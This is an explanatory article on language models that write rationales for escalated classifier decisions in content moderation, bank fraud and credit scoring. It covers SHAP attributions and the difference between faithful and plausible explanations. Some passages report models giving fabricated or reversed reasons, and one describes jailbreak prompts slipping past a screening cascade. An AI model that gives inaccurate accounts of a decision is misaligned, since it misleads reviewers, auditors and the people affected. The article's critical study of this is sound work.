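# Generated explanations for escalated classifier decisions, and the risk of fabricated reasons

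## What does it mean to explain only escalated decisions?

Online platforms, banks and AI companies automatically sort very large numbers of cases, such as comments, payments, loan applications and chatbot prompts. They usually do this with a classifier, a model that gives each case a score or a label but no reasons. Some operators have added a generative language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which they run only on cases that the classifier's score marks for closer treatment. Sending a case on in this way is called escalation. The second model, called the explanation model, writes a rationale, a short text for a person to read about why the classifier flagged the case. Because the explanation model didn't make the decision, the rationale can read well and still be wrong about it.

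### Scores, thresholds and two escalation rules

In an invented example, a local newspaper lets readers comment on its articles and runs a classifier that scores every comment for harassment, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harassment). The classifier computes the score from three facts about the comment, called features: the age of the writer's account, the number of complaints from other readers, and whether the text contains any word on a list of slurs. Someone writes, "People like you should be run out of this town," and the classifier scores the comment 0.58.

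The number has no effect until the newspaper sets a threshold, a score at which the treatment of a comment changes. With a single threshold at 0.5, the software would hide this comment and publish one that scored 0.49. Escalation adds another outcome, holding the comment and asking a person. Operators use two rules for escalation.

Under a high-threshold rule, the newspaper might escalate every comment that scores above 0.9 and publish the rest, including the comment at 0.58, without review. A bank that holds only its most suspicious payments for an analyst follows the same rule. Under an uncertain-band rule, the newspaper would automatically hide high-scoring comments and publish low-scoring ones, and escalate those in between. The comment at 0.58 would then go to a moderator, while a comment at 0.95 would be hidden without review.

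Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, give the band an exact form. Their system, GuardChain, screens prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a language model into producing harmful content. A prompt passes through a list of suspicious text patterns, then through a cheap classifier that runs on ordinary processors, and finally, if the cheap classifier has not settled the matter, through a small neural network on a graphics processor. With a score s, a decision boundary at 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, the rule is:

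- block the prompt if s > 0.65
- allow it if s < 0.35
- escalate it otherwise

GuardChain's last stage is another classifier and writes no text, so the paper provides evidence about escalation but not about explanations. Only 1.9% of the 5,924 test prompts from the same sources as the training data reached the last stage, compared with 20.3% of prompts from five sources outside the training data.

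Despite the higher figure, the band missed most of the unfamiliar attacks. Of the 3,196 in that set, 2,307 (72.2%) scored so low that the first classifier passed them as harmless without escalation. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 helped somewhat, raising the pipeline's F1 from 0.478 to 0.573. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and wrongly blocked prompts. Under this kind of rule, "uncertain" means only that the score is near the boundary. A classifier can be badly wrong at a score of 0.05, and such a case gets neither a reviewer nor a rationale.

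The choice of escalation rule also affects what the rationale has to explain. When a rule escalates cases that score above a high threshold, the rationale has to explain what raised the score. Cases in an uncertain band often have little evidence, or have some features that raise the score and others that lower it. For these cases, a rationale that lists only the features that raise it would mislead the reader even if every item were true.

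### Why the other cases get no explanation

One reason to explain only escalated decisions is that generating explanations takes time and money. Majhi and colleagues found that the fastest classifier they measured took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt and cost $0.17 per million prompts at Amazon's cloud prices of December 2025. A two-billion-parameter language model adapted to the same task took 48.5 milliseconds and cost $13.54, about eighty times as much, and it returned only a label. Writing a paragraph takes longer still, because a language model produces text one fragment after another. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of how platforms use these models, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) identify this sequential generation as a bottleneck for real-time moderation and describe platforms reserving large models for grey-area cases. In *Content Moderation by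 LLM*, Huang (2024) says a language model takes a few seconds to moderate one item, but allows that the technology may get faster.

Even if generating explanations were free, most would go unread. Huang, relying partly on Meta's account of its own practice, holds that the great majority of moderation cases are easy because it is clear whether the post breaks a rule. Nobody asks the newspaper to justify publishing a harmless comment about parking. An explanation is more likely to be read when a comment is escalated, because a moderator has to act on the comment, its writer may appeal, and the newspaper may later have to defend the outcome.

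Huang uses this division to argue more broadly that users mainly want easy cases decided accurately and quickly, under a system that is open about how it works. In hard cases, where reasonable people disagree about the right answer, users' acceptance depends on the quality of the reasons and on their chance to take part. Because screening everything with a language model would be expensive, Huang suggests using one as a second screener for cases that users have appealed or that an older classifier has marked as uncertain.

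This reasoning fits the high-threshold rule better than the uncertain band. Under the band, the person whose comment scored 0.95 loses it automatically and gets no generated rationale, although she has at least as much interest in a reason as the person whose comment scored 0.58. Huang also cites a finding that users who received some explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later, which supports explaining easy removals too. A fixed notice naming the broken rule would cover many of them with almost no extra work, though legal duties to give reasons may require more.

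### Three readers

The reviewer decides whether the flag stands. According to Huang, ordinary human moderators spend roughly 10 to 30 seconds on an item, so the explanation has to be short. It should name the rule at issue and point to the facts that raised the score and any that lowered it, so that the reviewer can check them against the case. Kath and colleagues describe language models doing related work at this stage, such as condensing long comment threads and drafting explanations tied to the platform's policy.

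The affected person is the commenter whose post the newspaper held, or the customer whose payment the bank stopped. She needs to know in plain words what the decision was based on and how to contest it. If the stated reason is false, she will use her appeal to argue against something that did not affect the decision.

An internal or external auditor examines many of the system's decisions for bias or drift over time. A single rationale is of little use for this. The auditor needs rationales that match the recorded scores and accurately describe the classifier's behaviour, because inaccurate ones can hide a pattern. If the newspaper's classifier penalises new accounts, for example, a thousand rationales about threatening language will conceal that. Kath and colleagues therefore say that an audit should evaluate the fidelity of rationales, among other things.

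One text will rarely serve all of these people. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to a lay reader, while a brief one may be easy to follow but leave much out. The report allows for different levels of detail for different audiences. A notice to the commenter can omit minor features and still be accurate in what it says, but including a reason that had no effect on the score would make even a short notice inaccurate.

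### Feature attribution and SHAP

Checking a rationale against the classifier requires some independent account of what drove the score. Feature attribution supplies one: a set of numbers saying how much each feature raised or lowered the output. A widely used method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a way of dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation adds the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the output, and averages over every possible order. The contributions then add up exactly:

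f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's output for this case, φ₀ is its average output, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one feature. Suppose the newspaper's comments score 0.10 on average. For the comment at 0.58, SHAP might give +0.31 for an account two days old, +0.20 for three complaints, and −0.03 for the text, which contains no listed slur. These contributions sum to 0.48, the difference between 0.58 and 0.10.

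An attribution can be wrong even if its numbers add up. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) discusses an older method, Saabas values, whose numbers add up but can violate consistency, the condition that a feature's number should not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. Within this additive family, only Shapley values meet both conditions and also give zero to a feature that is absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that someone must still decide how to calculate the output when some features are missing. To find what account age contributed, for example, an analyst has to replace it with something, perhaps the ages of other accounts, and a different replacement can produce different contributions. SHAP values are better evidence about a classifier than a fluent paragraph is, but they depend on this choice and reduce whatever the classifier computes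 to one number per feature.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

Suppose the explanation model generates the rationale "The comment threatens another reader with expulsion from the town, which the harassment rule forbids." The moderator agrees and removes the comment. The decision is correct because the comment does break the rule, and the rationale is plausible because a sensible reader finds it convincing. But the rationale is unfaithful, because a new account and three complaints drove the decision. The classifier had no feature that could detect the threat, and the one feature taken from the text slightly lowered the score.

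The error does no harm in the case of this comment. But if another two-day-old account posts thanks to the fire brigade and three pranksters report it, the classifier will return the same score of 0.58, because all three features are the same. A moderator who believed the first rationale will expect the classifier to recognise threats, and won't know that it is responding to these features.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses nearly the same definitions for language models that explain their own answers. In an escalation system, one model explains another's decision, so a faithful rationale must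 reflect the classifier's reasoning. The explanation model may find an excellent reason to remove the comment, but the rationale is faithful only if the classifier relied on that reason.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish the correctness of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation, since a system may describe accurately how it reached a wrong answer. In the fire brigade case, a faithful rationale would read, "The account is two days old and three readers complained." This is a weak reason for calling the comment harassment, and its weakness is useful because it prompts the moderator to look at the comment and release it. They also treat understandability as a separate property. A reader can understand that rationale without being persuaded by it.

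Jacovi and Goldberg discuss almost exactly this arrangement, in which a separate component writes text about another model's decision. They conclude that plausibility dominates and that there is "no faithfulness guarantee". Their example was a generator trained on human-written explanations, whereas an operator today may give a general language model the attribution numbers along with the case. Their conclusion is therefore better treated as a default assumption than as a measured failure rate. They also think that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

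Huang is more optimistic, and expects language models to write good explanations for decisions made by older classifiers or human moderators. The studies behind that view report that the explanations are fluent, persuasive, or similar to what people write, which is evidence that they are plausible. Huang acknowledges that language models sometimes invent things, but argues that imperfect explanations can still convince users and leave them generally satisfied. That may reassure a platform seeking acceptance, but a convincing explanation that is wrong about the classifier is a problem for a reviewer trying to spot false alarms, which are escalated cases that the classifier should not have flagged.

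An explanation can help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the explanations that highlight meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn" and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, on a given task or for a given kind of input. At the newspaper, an explanation that mentions the new account but omits the complaints is partly faithful. The explanation about a threat is a fabricated rationale, meaning that its reasons played no part in the decision or its facts are not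 in the case. The term does not imply intent to deceive. Real rationales are harder to place on this scale than those in this made-up example. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model.

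## How is such a system built, and what does the explanation model see?

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a classifier and an explanation model to find money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and quickly pass the money on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, from the account data to the analyst's verdict, and reproduces the prompt. The prompt matters because an explanation model can reliably report the classifier's reasons only if its input reveals them.

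### From 280 features to a weekly queue

The bank's classifier is LightGBM, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the earlier ones' errors. It scores customers rather than single payments, using 280 features. Most of these summarise transactions over the last 7, 30, 90 or 180 days, such as the number of people who sent the customer money, or how the past week's activity compares with that of the past six months. Others record the customer's age, the number of open accounts, and links to customers with suspicious transaction reports against them.

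OCBC trained the classifier on 2,176 customer records. The bank had labelled 1,680 of them as mules, either because the police had ordered the seizure of funds or because its own analysts had confirmed the case. It then added unlabelled customers as presumed non-mules until there were five non-mules for every mule. The classifier therefore learns partly from analysts' past judgements.

OCBC's system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which the bank's three full-time analysts can investigate about 100. OCBC set a high threshold of 0.8, the value with the best F1. In a test on four weeks of data from December 2025, about 91% of the cases above the threshold were mules, and about 82% of the mules scored above it. The test covered only reviewed cases, so it doesn't measure how many mules remained among the thousands of customers nobody reviewed.

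For each escalated case, or alert, software then calculates SHAP values, which here add up to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the customer is a mule. A contribution of +0.34 multiplies the odds by e^0.34, or about 1.4, rather than adding 34 percentage points to the probability. The software keeps the ten features with the largest contributions, positive or negative, and drops the other 270.

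Dropping the other features may leave out much of what determined the score. Across 400 scored customers, the 15 most influential features accounted for about 46% of the total size of all contributions. The ten features chosen for a particular customer may cover more of that customer's score, because the software selects them separately for each customer. Even so, a rationale based on ten features could contain only true statements and still omit many small contributions that together pushed the customer over the threshold.

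### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

The explanation model is GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. OCBC chose it after comparing three models on 20 alerts, and runs it on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor on its own premises so that customer data never leaves the bank. The prompt contains the customer's score and its percentile. For each of the ten features, it gives:

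- the feature's name and what the name means
- the customer's value, with the median and 90th percentile across all cases
- the SHAP contribution and its direction

The bank instructs the model to identify red flags that explain the score, in simple language. The model may cite only the ten features and may not speculate beyond the data. It must answer in JSON, a structured text format, with fields for the red flags, the reasons for them and the names of the supporting features. An analyst can use those names to check a red flag against the numbers.

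In Zhang and colleagues' example of the translation they want, a feature called txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum, with a SHAP value of +0.34, becomes "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". The phrase is much easier to read and faithful in what it includes, but it omits how much the spike counted.

The prompt still leaves room for mistakes. Some of the ten features may have lowered the score, but the output format has no field for evidence in the customer's favour. The percentiles can also mislead, because they compare the customer with other customers and don't show how each feature affected the score. A value above the 90th percentile looks suspicious even if it barely affected the score or lowered it. Specialists can also misread whether a feature raises or lowers risk. Zhang and colleagues report that low transaction activity lowers SHAP values, which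 means lower predicted risk, but then conclude that inactive accounts are the stronger sign of a mule.

In one published rationale, the explanation model wrote that the "entity" had been around for over 32 years and that this, together with a recent surge in activity, could indicate "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". OCBC's features include both how long someone has been a customer and their age in days. If 32 years is the customer's age, the remark about established accounts has no basis. Either way, the classifier only turned numbers into a probability, so the explanation model supplied the suggested motive. The analyst confirmed this customer as a mule, so the decision was probably right.

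### What the yield measures

OCBC judges the system mainly by its yield, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm as mules. In live use the yield was 89%, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier rules, which flagged customers when individual features crossed fixed limits. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the improvement didn't come from sending analysts fewer cases.

The 89% yield is good evidence that the classifier and the analysts together find mules more efficiently than the rules and the analysts did, but not that the rationales are true. The yield would be the same if the bank deleted every rationale and the analysts reached the same verdicts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a research review, makes a similar point about EXPLICATE, which combines attributions with generated rationales to analyse phishing.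 Its accurate labels do not show whether the rationale directs reviewers to the right evidence.

The analysts did find the rationales useful, because they could decide more quickly whether an alert looked plausible before starting a full investigation. An earlier version of the system showed them SHAP values as charts, which took a long time to interpret. They also thought the rationales could help when a customer's behaviour looked suspicious but little money had moved, since the bank could monitor such accounts for a few weeks. A rationale can therefore affect how the bank treats someone before any suspicious payment is made.

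The analysts' verdicts go back into the system as labels for retraining. If a convincing but false rationale led an analyst to confirm an innocent customer as a mule, the retrained classifier would learn from that mistake. The yield would also go up, so it couldn't be used to detect the error. Zhang and colleagues don't report this happening, and a full investigation should prevent many such errors. But because the analysts have read the rationales, their verdicts can't serve as an independent check on them.

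### Computing time and reading time

GPT-OSS-120B takes 5.7 seconds on average to write a rationale. At that speed, explaining 100 alerts a week takes less than ten minutes. Explaining 25,000 cases, the middle of OCBC's weekly range, would take about 40 hours, so the bank's single processor could explain every case it scores and still be idle for most of the week.

Analysts could not keep up with 25,000 rationales a week. At one minute each, reading them would take 417 hours, more than ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Investigating a case takes far longer than reading about it. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Royal Bank of Canada can spend up to twenty minutes reviewing one cheque fraud alert. At that rate, even 100 alerts would take 33 hours. Computing costs are therefore a poor reason for OCBC to explain only escalated cases, and the bank has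 plenty of processor time left to check each rationale before an analyst reads it.

Card payments leave less time for an explanation. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank that scores about 4.2 million card transactions a day and allows 200 milliseconds for each, including the explanation. At OCBC's speed, explaining every transaction would keep about 277 processors busy around the clock if each generated one rationale at a time, and each rationale would arrive more than five seconds late.

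The bank's reported fraud rate of 0.08%, precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.83 imply that it flags about 3,900 payments a day. One processor would need just over six hours to generate rationales for these, and the bank could generate each one after blocking or holding the payment. At this volume, escalation saves a great deal of computing as well as reading time.

### What each input reveals about the classifier

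OCBC's explanation model receives a fairly detailed record of what affected the score. Other operators give their models less information, or information about the case instead of the classifier. The table shows what each kind of input would add for the invented newspaper comment "People like you should be run out of this town," which scored 0.58.

| Input to the explanation model | What the newspaper would supply | What this reveals about the classifier |
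|---|---|---|
| Case and label | The comment and the label "harassment" | The outcome |
| Score | 0.58, with a threshold at 0.5 | How far the case was from the threshold |
| Feature attributions | +0.31 for the new account, +0.20 for the complaints, −0.03 for the text | Which features moved the score, in which direction and by how much |
| Retrieved evidence or policy text | The harassment rule, or similar comments | Nothing, unless the material includes the classifier's own outputs |

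With only the comment and the label, the explanation model couldn't mention the account's age and would probably cite the threat.

#### The case and the label

Hive, which sells moderation software, offers a product with this design. Its classifier assigns each text one of four severity levels, from 0 (benign) to 3 (most severe), in categories such as bullying and hate. According to Hive's *Text Moderation Explanations*, a request to the explanation model has three fields: the text, the category and the level. Hive calls the level a score, but it doesn't show how confident the classifier was. In Hive's example, the classifier rates "You are the worst person I have ever met" 2 for bullying, and the explanation model describes it as a disparaging statement about an individual, without profanity.

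That may be a good account of what level 2 means. Hive trained the explanation model on examples labelled by native speakers, so it may well have learned what sort of text belongs at each level. But the request to the explanation model would have been the same even if the classifier had reacted only to the word "worst", as it might have. A customer could also submit the sentence with level 0, and the explanation model would have to explain why it was harmless.

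Hive's *Model Explainability With Text Moderation* (2024) presents the product as a way to understand why the classifier gave a text its score, and notes that customers especially wanted this for foreign languages. A moderator who can't read Hindi also can't check a rationale against a Hindi post, so demand is particularly strong where readers are least able to spot a mistake.

FlowShield, a research system for detecting cryptocurrency laundering, gives its explanation model a much fuller description of the case but hardly any more information about the classifier. The classifier, described in *FLOWSHIELD* (Fu, Deppeler and colleagues, 2026), combines a text description of each transaction with a list of numbers representing the positions of the sender and receiver in the wider network of transactions. The text describes the type of transaction, such as a direct transfer or a swap between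 currencies, and where the money came from and went next.

When the classifier flags transactions as laundering, the software links them into a flow and puts their text descriptions into a prompt for GPT-4o. GPT-4o writes a report for investigators that summarizes the laundering process and lists red flags. It can infer that the classifier flagged these transactions, but the text descriptions don't show how much each fact counted toward the decision or what the network data contributed.

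The descriptions matter to the classifier in general. When Fu and colleagues removed the part that identifies transaction types, F1 fell from 97.2% to 89.7% on Ethereum transactions from the 2025 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. But 89.7% is still high, so the classifier also gets a lot from its other inputs. If it flagged a particular transaction mainly because of the surrounding addresses, GPT-4o might still write about currency swaps.

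Three blockchain security experts rated 50 of the reports, giving average scores above 8.5 out of 10 for correctness, explainability and convincingness. A report counted as correct if it matched the flow of funds. This is useful to an investigator, who has to trace the money regardless of what caused the flag. The ratings support using the text as a report on suspicious transactions, but they are not evidence that the text explains why the classifier flagged them.

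#### The score

From a score of 0.58, the newspaper's explanation model could report that the case was close to the threshold, but not why. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a research system for moderating Reddit, gives its explanation model more than a single number. In one version, five small language models, each trained on a different type of rule violation, such as incivility or spam, vote on whether to remove a comment. A separate classifier weights each vote by how relevant that model is. GPT-4o receives a record of the decision and reports the votes, the weights and the overall confidence to the moderator. As long as it copies these correctly, that part of the rationale is faithful.

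GPT-4o is also prompted to pick out up to three passages in the comment that "likely led to the moderation outcome". The votes and weights don't show which words influenced the models, so GPT-4o has to guess. The moderator sees these guesses next to the copied figures, in the same format. Goyal and colleagues checked by hand that the explanations reflected the record of the decision, and found them reliable. That check can confirm that the explanations report the votes correctly, but not that the selected passages had any effect on the decision.

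Even the part of a rationale that is faithful to the weights may be wrong about the comment. The classifier that supplies those weights identified the right type of violation in 62% of test cases. A rationale could be right that the incivility model had the most weight even though the comment was spam.

#### Feature attributions

Attributions remove much of the guesswork, provided they cover everything that goes into the score. ChequeMark's score is a weighted sum of three models' outputs. One model is trained on known fraud, another measures how unusual a client is, and the third analyzes the client's network of transactions. SHAP values for the first model alone would leave out any risk from the network, so Xu and colleagues also give the language model data on which parts of the network influenced the result. They evaluated the system on synthetic data, so its performance on real deposits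 is still unknown.

Attributions also give the explanation model little basis for describing how features worked together. Both of OCBC's sample rationales attribute the risk to several factors "combined". LightGBM can learn combinations, for example that many senders are suspicious only if the account is new. But the prompt has one SHAP value for each feature, and those values would not show whether the classifier had used such a combination or had added separate effects. The factors may have combined as the rationales say, but the prompt contains no evidence of it.

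#### Retrieved evidence and policy text

Software can also search a collection of documents or past cases and add relevant material to the prompt. Kath and colleagues describe research in which outside knowledge, including information about slurs and current events, helped language models distinguish levels of abuse and write explanations closer to human ones. Such material can improve what a rationale says about the comment or the rule, but it adds no information about the classifier. If the newspaper supplied its harassment rule, the rationale about the threat could quote the rule and sound more authoritative, but it would still leave out the new account and the complaints.

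Retrieval can even introduce new false reasons, because a retrieved fact can be true without having affected the classifier's score. The newspaper's software might find that the same person had posted insults elsewhere. A moderator may want to know that, but the classifier has no feature for it, so a rationale that gave the insults as the reason for the score would be fabricated.

The retrieved material reveals more about the classifier when it includes scores and attributions from other cases. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) proposes this for payment fraud. Software finds similar past transactions and compares their SHAP values with those of the payment under review. The language model then explains why the classifier scored them differently, and a fixed program checks its answer against the recorded evidence. In the newspaper's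 case, a moderator could compare the comment with an identical one from an old account that nobody had complained about. If the old account's comment scored much lower, that would show that the threat didn't cause the difference.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a fixed classifier scores the cases, and a language model then investigates a limited set of them, using predefined tools to obtain evidence. The model also reaches its own verdict, which may differ from the classifier's, so its rationale has to explain that verdict rather than the classifier's decision. The study therefore evaluates separately whether the verdict is correct and whether a reviewer can check the rationale.

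## Why can the written reason differ from the classifier's reason?

Very different classifiers can give the same case the same score. An explanation model that receives only the case, the label and the score has too little information to identify which classifier produced the score, so the reason it writes is a guess based on the case. Attributions reduce the guesswork but still allow other errors.

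### Two classifiers, one score

Suppose the newspaper has trained two candidates for a new classifier, F and G, on its archive of moderated comments. Each checks for two features, the name of a religious group and an insult. Each starts from log-odds of −2 and adds a fixed amount for every feature it detects. A reader writes, "The Methodists on the council are idiots," which has both features.

| Classifier | Start | Group name | Insult | Log-odds | Score |
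|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | −2 | +2.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| G | −2 | 0 | +3.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Both classifiers flag the comment at a threshold of 0.5, but F does so mainly because of the word "Methodists", which G ignores. So F would also flag "The Methodists are holding a jumble sale on Saturday", with a score of 0.62, while G would score it 0.12.

The newspaper asks an explanation model for the main reason behind the flag, and supplies the comment, the label "harassment" and the score of 0.82. This input is the same whichever classifier the newspaper is running. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the input determines how likely each possible rationale is, and those probabilities are also the same for F and G. Call the probability of a rationale that is faithful to F p(F), and the probability of one that is faithful to G p(G). The first kind has to name the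 group as the main reason and the second has to name the insult. No rationale can do both, so:

p(F) + p(G) ≤ 1

If the explanation model gives the insult as the reason 95% of the time, it can be right about F at most 5% of the time. A better language model could shift probability from one reason to the other, but the two probabilities still couldn't sum to more than 1. Scoring the comment again with the insult deleted would tell the two classifiers apart, but the explanation model doesn't have that second score.

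The limit depends on how specific the rationale is. "The comment contains something the classifier associates with harassment" is true of both classifiers. "An insult raised the score" is also true of both, though for F it omits the larger contribution. A moderator who read either sentence still wouldn't know whether to expect a flag on the jumble sale.

Real classifiers can differ in much the same way. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, trained 200 small neural networks on the same artificial data, changing only the random seed. Among the best 3%, validation accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 93.6%. Yet for some inputs, these networks made the same prediction but differed in which changes to the input would raise the score. Brunet and colleagues also found, on three insurance and credit datasets, that switching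 between nearly equivalent models could give the same applicant contradictory explanations.

The reasons can differ partly because features often occur together. If most comments in the archive that name the Methodists also insult them, the archive contains little evidence about whether the name or the insult should carry the weight. Brunet and colleagues prove a version of this for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Among models that fit the data almost equally well, the range of weights a feature can have widens as it becomes more strongly correlated with another feature. If that range includes both positive and negative weights, the same fact about an applicant can count in her favor under one model and against her under another.

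Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call this decision-basis multiplicity, meaning that similarly accurate models make the same prediction from different features. They trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, or other random parts of training. Attributions suggested that networks with similar accuracy could rely on different features. But they warn that disagreement between attributions isn't conclusive evidence that two networks work differently inside. We know that F and G work differently because the table shows their weights.

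### When the guess is right

The argument about F and G doesn't mean that rationales are usually wrong. If the newspaper runs G, an explanation model that always cites the insult will always be right about this comment. Language models are trained on a lot of text about harassment, fraud and credit, and classifiers trained on human decisions often use the same evidence that people discuss.

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, provides some support for this. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each label. Patil also trained simple classifiers on the same datasets, with a visible weight for each word. When DeepSeek-R1's label was correct, its explanation tended to mention more of the words that supported the label in the simple classifier and fewer of those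 that counted against it, even though it had not seen the weights. But the vocabulary in these tasks is fairly obvious. Also, when the label was wrong, the explanations mentioned more of the words that counted against it. A false alarm is a wrong label, so there is less reason to expect its explanation to be a good guess.

The fit may be much poorer for tables of financial data. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared SHAP values for language models with those for LightGBM, the type of classifier OCBC uses, on the same classification tasks. They agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the score only 50–60% of the time on average, little better than chance. The way a language model would judge such a case is therefore a weak guide to how LightGBM judges it.

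Even a guess that is usually right is based on general knowledge, not on the newspaper's classifier. If the newspaper replaced G with F, the rationales for comments like the one about the council would stay the same, and they would now be wrong. The guess is also most likely to be wrong when a classifier has learned something a sensible person wouldn't expect, such as treating any mention of Methodists as a sign of harassment, and this is the kind of fault a moderator most needs to hear about.

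### What attributions repair, and what they leave

Once the newspaper adds attributions to the prompt, the inputs for F and G differ. One set of attributions gives most of the weight to the group name, and the other gives all of it to the insult. The limit on p(F) + p(G) no longer applies, and an explanation model that reported the feature with the largest contribution could be right about both classifiers. This is a large improvement, but the attributions have to be suitable, the prompt has to include enough of them, and the explanation model has to report them correctly.

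#### The numbers themselves

SHAP values depend on which other cases the software compares the case with. For a classifier that simply adds up its features, like F, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in this comment (1 if present, 0 if absent) and its average in a set of reference comments. If a tenth of all the newspaper's comments name the group and a tenth contain an insult, the values for F are:

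- group name: 2.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.25
- insult: 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose the reference set contains only comments on articles about the Methodists. Nine-tenths of these name the group, and a tenth still contain an insult. The group name's value falls to 2.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.25, and the insult becomes the main reason. Both sets of values are correct, but the first compares the comment with everything readers write, and the second only with comments on articles about the Methodists. An explanation model can copy either set perfectly, but the moderator won't know which comparison was used unless the rationale mentions it.

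Attributions can also credit one feature with the effect of another. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit classifier from 32,581 loan applications, with features that included the lender's grade for each loan, from A to G. In a simple linear model of the same data, an earlier default was one of the strongest signs of risk. In their classifier it ranked sixteenth out of seventeen features because, they argue, the grade already reflects it. A rationale that cited the grade would be faithful to the classifier, but an applicant wouldn't learn from it that her old default had probably counted against her through the grade.

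Another attribution method may also rank the features differently. Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the case. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but the feature LIME ranked first was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging such rankings produces an order that neither method supports.

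#### The shortened list

Like OCBC, Pratama and Tseng passed along only the largest attributions. Their prompt included the top four, which on average made up 72.3% of the total size of an applicant's attributions.

The part of the classifier's reason missing from the prompt can include every feature that counted against the person. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable decisions by classifiers for credit, employment and education. Each prompt contained the person's full record and the three features with the largest SHAP values. One classifier predicted which school students would fail their final year, and the researchers treated those with a predicted probability above 10% as assigned to remedial classes. In a third of these cases, all three features in the prompt had lowered the predicted risk.

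An accurate rationale for such a student could have been short: the main features were in her favour, but her predicted risk was still above a low threshold. Instead, two of the language models, Ministral-14B and Mistral Large, described some of the favourable features as problems. Rationales for students who had never failed a class included the claim that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The researchers had set the threshold low to get enough unfavourable decisions to study, so the problem may be rarer at a bank that escalates only scores above 0.8. It is more of a concern when a bank escalates scores in an uncertain band.

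#### The wording

An explanation model can be given the right numbers and still write the wrong reason, because it can rely on what feature names and values usually suggest. In one of Van den Bulck and colleagues' datasets, a classifier predicted which employees would leave, and having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote that it raised the risk in 37 of 39 cases, because longer experience goes with stability and commitment. That is a reasonable belief about employees in general, but the SHAP value in the prompt contradicted the explanation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* similarly suggests that language models' explanations of their own classifications depend more on associations with feature names than on patterns in the data.

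Language models can also misread banking terms. When OCBC compared three models, Zhang and colleagues found that misreading the ratio of credits to debits was one of the most common errors. A credit in this data is money coming into the account, so a model that got the ratio backwards could describe someone receiving money as sending it. Another common error was exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. For a contribution of +0.34 in log-odds, a tenfold exaggeration would turn a 1.4-fold increase in the odds into a 30-fold one.

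Giving a model the full record can also lead it to depart from the attributions. Van den Bulck and colleagues' student records included health, which the classifier did not use, and the prompt stated this. With the rest of the record unchanged, a label of bad health raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's rationales that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. Some included a warning that poor health could hurt the student's performance. The rationale changed even though the reason for the decision did not, which is the reverse of what happened with F and G.

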